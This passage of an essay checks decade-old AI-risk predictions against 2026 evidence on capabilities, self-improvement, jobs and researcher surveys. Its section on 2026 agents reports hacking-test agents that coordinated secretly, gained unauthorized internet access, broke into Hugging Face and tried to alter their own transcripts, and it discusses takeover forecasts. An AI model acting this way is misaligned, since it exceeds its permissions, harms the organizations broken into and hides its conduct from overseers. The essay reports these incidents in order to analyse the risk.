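Forecasts of particular abilities are easier to score, and researchers have expected some too late and others too early. In the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine learning researchers gave even odds that a program would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. The same researchers gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by 2022, but no robot could do so that year.

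In 2015, Bart Selman was unsure whether computers would become great mathematicians. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and warned that some could contain errors.

METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days later, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

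*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. METR's best-known figures require only 50 percent success, so the one-week and three-hour figures are probably not comparable.

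Part of the same update supported the sceptics. METR added tasks that call for judgment, and asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of these tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but much less well where nobody can quickly say what a good answer is.

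Ramez Naam, whose 2015 collection of researchers unworried about AI risk prompted Scott Alexander's list, thinks the charts mislead for this reason. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. Naam's evidence is closer to ordinary work than any benchmark, but it covers only a few months and includes almost nothing from Anthropic, which has released less detail.

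### Self-improvement

Hawking said in 2014 that full AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Nobody can judge that prediction yet, because few people think full AI exists. People have begun to use AI to develop better AI faster, which is a weaker form of what he described.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI use accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees had claimed up to a twelvefold increase in their own speed, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

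Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying that it could help competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR also warned that the years it used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

A pace that has doubled will not necessarily keep increasing. Selman objected in 2015 that each improvement would be harder than the last, which would eventually stall the process. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this objection in some detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Eric Horvitz, who in 2015 did not expect people to lose control of AI.

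Their analysis depends on a number called r, which measures how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency has the same effect as doubling the workforce. Each doubling of total research requires twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2ʳ. If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last (2 ÷ 2^1.5), and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, it takes 23 percent longer, and progress slows down, as Selman expected.

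Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. But the estimates are based on little data, and experiments may need ever more computing power, which more AI researchers alone cannot supply. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) similarly cautions that results from existing programs that rewrite their own code don't demonstrate self-sustaining growth in general intelligence. The evidence still doesn't justify Hawking's "would", but Selman's objection is no longer as strong as it seemed.

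### Dates the warners gave

Elon Musk gave the clearest dated warning of the period. In a November 2014 comment that soon disappeared from Edge, a website where scientists discuss ideas, he wrote that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was "in the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". He did not define "seriously dangerous", but nothing most people would call that had happened by November 2024. The break-in at Hugging Face came 20 months after his deadline and killed nobody. He was also wrong when he told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years.

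Shane Legg's forecast is harder to judge. He said that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s, but added, in an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, that "many people won't accept that this has happened". At the end of 2011 he had given a range of dates, with 2025 the most likely year and 2028 the average. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3 percent of researchers thought human-level AI already existed and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. Legg was wrong by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but he was much closer than Ng or Brooks, and he foresaw an AI boom around 2020 followed by a decade of rapid progress. His added remark makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove, since he could take disagreement as confirmation.

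More recent warners have changed their dates repeatedly. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone by the mid-2030s. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays a Guardian report from around the start of 2026 that they had moved their forecasts to the early 2030s for autonomous programming and 2034 for superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his own date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues later responded to METR's study of Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasting that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately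 slowed progress.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) traces these shifts person by person, with predicted dates moving later during 2025 and sooner in 2026. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these forecasters publish their reasons, but a date that moves by years within months is a poor basis for planning around any particular year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks that some people are overreacting. He notes that small errors in an estimate of acceleration lead to large errors in the date.

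Paul Christiano's forecast can be tested soonest. He helped develop the training on human preferences that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. In September, Chivers (2026) quoted him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November he thought that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi. If neither has happened by the end of 2027, that will be some evidence against him, but it won't be decisive, because he described a possibility rather than the outcome he thought most likely.

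### Old methods or new ideas?

Ng and Bengio thought human-level AI needed important new ideas, and Brooks thought nobody could count on another success like deep learning. What followed can reasonably be interpreted in two ways.

On one reading, the methods of 2015 went much further than their critics expected. The leading systems are still many-layered neural networks trained by backpropagation, which researchers were already using in the 1980s, and predicting the next word is also an old idea. Much of the gain came from making the networks larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but more than a hundred times as many parameters, and it could do many things that GPT-2 could not.

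On the other reading, researchers found the new ideas, none of which existed in usable form in 2015. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It processes the words of a passage in parallel instead of one after another, which made enormous training runs practical. Training on human preferences dates from the same year. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in 2024.

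Ng was right that the field needed new ideas, but they were less different than he expected. His evidence has held up better than his conclusion. People still learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs. Companies never closed that gap, but they collected far more text, and the models learned to translate.

Whether current methods can lead to human-level AI is still an open question. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 percent of researchers thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought present methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. Judging by the percentages, 23 people said human-level AI already existed but only 20 said existing methods could produce it, so at least three gave answers that are hard to reconcile. The poll was small and its question vague, but if the results are roughly right, the view that something important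 is missing is still respectable after a decade of rapid progress.

### What the agents did in 2026

LeCun claimed that machines would not resist control or do harm in pursuit of a goal unless someone designed them to. Until 2026, most of the evidence against this claim came from situations researchers had staged.

In July OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of hacking exercises to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The researchers running the test did not know what was happening, according to Insider.gr, a Greek site that carried a Bloomberg analysis in September. Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic reported that its models had broken into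 three organizations during misconfigured tests.

These incidents contradict the strong form of the goals claim. Nobody had asked for a message board or a break-in, and the agents seem to have used both as means to an end, much as Russell's robot locks the kitchen door. The incidents also count against LeCun's confidence that engineers would catch such problems in time, because the people in charge found out afterwards.

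The agent's attempt to alter the transcripts matters more than the break-in. An agent that has practised hacking will naturally hack, but altering the transcripts would hide information from the people who would correct the agent, and Bostrom's critics doubted resistance to correction more than any other step in his argument. The agent may again have been imitating humans, since human hackers also cover their tracks.

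None of this by itself shows that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were trying to do well on a test, OpenAI contained them once it knew, and nobody died. To threaten humanity, a system would have to keep going while people tried to stop it and be able to do harm on a vast scale. Roughly the same incidents would also be expected if AI never causes anything worse than ordinary accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a break-in like this was 90 percent likely by 2026 if advanced AI will eventually escape control, and 60 percent likely if it won't. Someone who gave eventual escape a 10 percent chance should then raise that to about 14 percent.

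Brooks was partly right. He expected belligerent machines to appear long before any superintelligence, and such machines have appeared. He also expected people to adjust well enough. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2026 that they were open to slowing down, but it is too early to tell whether he was right about this.

### Job loss

Ng, Etzioni and several others thought job loss deserved attention before runaway AI. They were right about the order, since AI affected employment before it threatened anyone's survival. They were less accurate about the details. Ng had singled out truck drivers, but driverless trucks were still rare a decade later. Hinton, who was not yet warning about extinction, made a bolder prediction. He told an audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, but American hospitals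 were short of radiologists in 2025.

The job losses that economists can measure are in office work, mostly among the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022 employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, had fallen 13 percent relative to that of their peers in less exposed jobs. But in Denmark, a 2025 study of 11 exposed occupations by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ruled out average effects of more than about 1 percent on earnings or hours in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Both results can be right, since employers may stop hiring beginners long before they cut the pay or hours of existing staff.

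On this evidence, the nearer harm is real but still limited. Most researchers still rank such harms above a takeover, as the dismissers did. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, around 70 percent thought the same of growing inequality, and 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

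The researchers' inference that safety research could wait does not hold up. In the same survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted more of it, compared with 48 percent in 2016. Some of the early work had proved useful by then, and in 2026 safety became an immediate commercial problem. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, wrote that September that safety was an increasingly direct constraint on developing the leading models.

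### How many researchers are worried

The claim that only outsiders worried was already false in 2015, and it became hard even to make in May 2023. That month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Ng did not sign, which ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Legg and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that many of them were independent of industry, which answers the suspicion that companies were advertising. But people chose whether to sign, so the list, like Alexander's, gives only a minimum number of worried researchers, not the share who were worried.

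The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers for the probability that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent. A year later, the median was 10 percent and the average was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. The wording includes a permanent loss of control that people survive, so these are not estimates of extinction alone.

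Experts also disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He is right that an outsider can't simply adopt the expert answer. But a 1 percent risk is far higher than people accept from a power station or an airline, so even many of the less worried respondents had reason to want precautions.

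The views of the best-known individuals moved further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates from below 0.01 percent, by LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though these use different definitions and time spans. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That caveat should apply to all the estimates, including LeCun's.

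Researchers can also worry about a disaster without making it their main concern. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts' respondents were split on whether AI development should slow down. In December 2024, 34 percent were most optimistic about a faster pace, 29 percent about the existing pace and 34 percent about a slower one.

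Opinion may have shifted since. Nearly 40 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half wanted frontier development slowed or stopped. The two reports may concern the same poll, so they may not be separate evidence. Almost half of the Cybernews respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

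Concern about existential risk has become much more respectable since 2015. In the September paper, Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz and their co-authors, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, treat the extinction or marginalization of humanity as an extreme outcome that governments should prepare against. LeCun and Ng still reject the fear, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized deep learning, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction.

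### The claims at the end of 2026

| Claim | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is hundreds of years away (Ng, Brooks) | Contrary to most current forecasts, not refuted | The arrival of such a system |
| It is decades away (LeCun, Etzioni) | Open, and close to the survey medians | Etzioni's 25 years end in 2041 |
| No superintelligence by March 2026 (the Fellows) | Correct | Settled for nearly everyone |
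| Something seriously dangerous by late 2024 (Musk) | Wrong on any ordinary reading | Settled |
| Human-level AI by the mid-2020s (Legg) | Wrong by strict definitions, disputed by some researchers | An agreed test |
| Full AI will redesign itself ever faster (Hawking) | Open; AI already speeds up AI research | Measurements over several generations of models, with the evidence public |
| The methods of 2015 do not lead to human-level AI | Too pessimistic so far; new ideas also helped | A human-level system, and a look at how it works |
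| Machines cause harm or resist control only if someone builds that in | Strong form contradicted in 2026 | Tests that separate planning from imitation in more capable systems |
| Nearer harms such as job loss come first | Right about the order, wrong about many details | Employment data over the next decade |
| Safety research can wait | Wrong | Largely settled; its value against a superintelligence is unknown |
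| Only outsiders worry | False | Settled by surveys |
| Advanced AI may cause human extinction | Open | Only a catastrophe could prove it; a tested method of control would make it much less likely |
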